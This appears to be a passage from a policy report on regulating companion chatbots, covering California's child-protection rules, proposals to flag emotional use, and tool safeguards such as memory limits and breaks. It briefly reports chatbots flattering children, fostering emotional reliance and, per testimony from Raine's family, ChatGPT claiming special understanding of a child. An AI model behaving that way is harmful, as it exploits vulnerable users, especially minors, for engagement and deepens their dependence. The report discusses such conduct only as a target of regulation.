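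According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, children's accounts will by default have no push notifications and no memory of past conversations, with some exceptions on memory for those aged 16 and over. Children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

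Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. The chatbot may not claim a special understanding of the child. In testimony that Shi and colleagues quote, Raine's family described ChatGPT making such claims. Operators may not sell children's data or use personal information to target advertising at them in a chat.

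The time limits would affect only very heavy use, and even the heaviest user in the MIT trial of ChatGPT averaged well below them. A teenager could talk about the same argument for 50 minutes every evening without reaching either limit. The rules on flattery and encouraging reliance apply from the first minute, but they are harder to enforce because a prosecutor would have to show when sympathy becomes encouragement to rely on the chatbot.

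Another rule requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device made for that purpose. Kwesi and colleagues report that the American regulator had authorised no AI device for mental health. A company might now hesitate to offer teenagers something useful, such as a reframing exercise like the one Sharma and colleagues tested in a chatbot.

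Adam's Law also seems to leave a temporary gap in protection. It removes SB 243's specific duties to minors, including the break reminders, when it takes effect in January 2027, but most of the new duties start six months later. It also uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so neither law covers a song generator that falls outside that definition, and a 14-year-old could use one to make sad songs all night without any of these limits.

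Other states have drawn the boundary differently. Eichen and Leong say that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. State rules may not last, because the Trump administration proposed in March 2026 that federal law override state AI laws.

### Regulating months instead of conversations

Shi and colleagues think laws like SB 243 regulate on the wrong timescale. Even if a law requires every conversation to be safe, people may still gradually stop confiding in each other. Their evidence is that preferences shifted towards AI after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT.

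They propose that every chatbot should warn new users about this possibility and tell them when a practical conversation has turned into emotional support. If the woman asked for help with an email to her manager and began to describe how humiliated she felt, a short notice would appear. Companies would have to stop using engagement measures to shape emotional conversations, limit how much a chatbot remembers from them, and occasionally suggest that the user talk to a friend, relative or professional. Large companies would also publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with more loneliness or less contact with other people.

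The most serious objection to tracking how often people turn to a chatbot for emotional support is privacy. To notice that someone has done so after every bad day since March, the company has to classify her feelings and keep a record of them for months. This is the kind of record people most want to delete, and keeping it is hard to reconcile with a limit on the chatbot's memory. Keeping the count on her own phone, or storing only the number of emotional conversations and not their content, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

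The notices could also do harm. Someone who finally describes a humiliating day and is then told that the conversation has become emotional may feel she has done something wrong and close the chatbot without calling anyone. The audits, like the surveys of Character.AI users, could find a correlation between heavy use and loneliness without showing which causes the other. Companies could learn more by randomly assigning users to versions with and without a feature such as memory, then measuring how often they see other people.

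The evidence may not justify rules for everyone. The preference shift was in what people said they would do, and two weeks without AI reduced loneliness only slightly. That seems enough to justify removing engagement targets from emotional conversations, since users would lose little, but it is a weaker case for interrupting millions of conversations with warnings.

### Safeguards in the tools themselves

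Developers can add safeguards before a law requires them. The simplest is to ask what the person wants before generating anything. NoRe does this, but Park and colleagues did not compare it with a version that didn't ask, and its "maintain" option was ambiguous. It might be clearer to ask how the person would like to feel in an hour, though nobody has shown that answering this question helps people feel better later.

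After two or three sad songs, a generator could offer a calmer one. Starcke and colleagues found that it helps to end on happy music, which gives this idea some support, but the researchers chose the music and the participants had been sad for only a few minutes. Someone who wants to feel understood may not want the calmer song and should be able to refuse it. The month-long Music eScape trial found no benefit from playlists planned to shift mood, so offering a calmer song may help for one evening but make little difference over a month.

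The evidence for prompts to contact other people is weaker. MindScape's questions about social life led one student to get in touch with friends more often, but relationship scores fell overall. A prompt that mentions a sister the user used to phone would probably work better than general advice to reach out, but the tool would have to store information about her.

Limiting a chatbot's memory therefore involves a trade-off. A chatbot that forgets earlier conversations about the manager can't point out that the user keeps returning to the subject. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, 114 people valued continuity, and one compared a chatbot without memory to meeting a new therapist every time. The researchers tested only how people thought a memory switch would affect them, and it is unknown whether forgetting makes users less dependent.

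A long break is the safeguard with the best evidence, since Zhao and colleagues tested one in a randomised experiment. But they paid people to take it and blocked the websites, and a company that depends on return visits is unlikely to do either. A pause button that stops reminders and keeps the diary safe for two weeks would be cheap to test.
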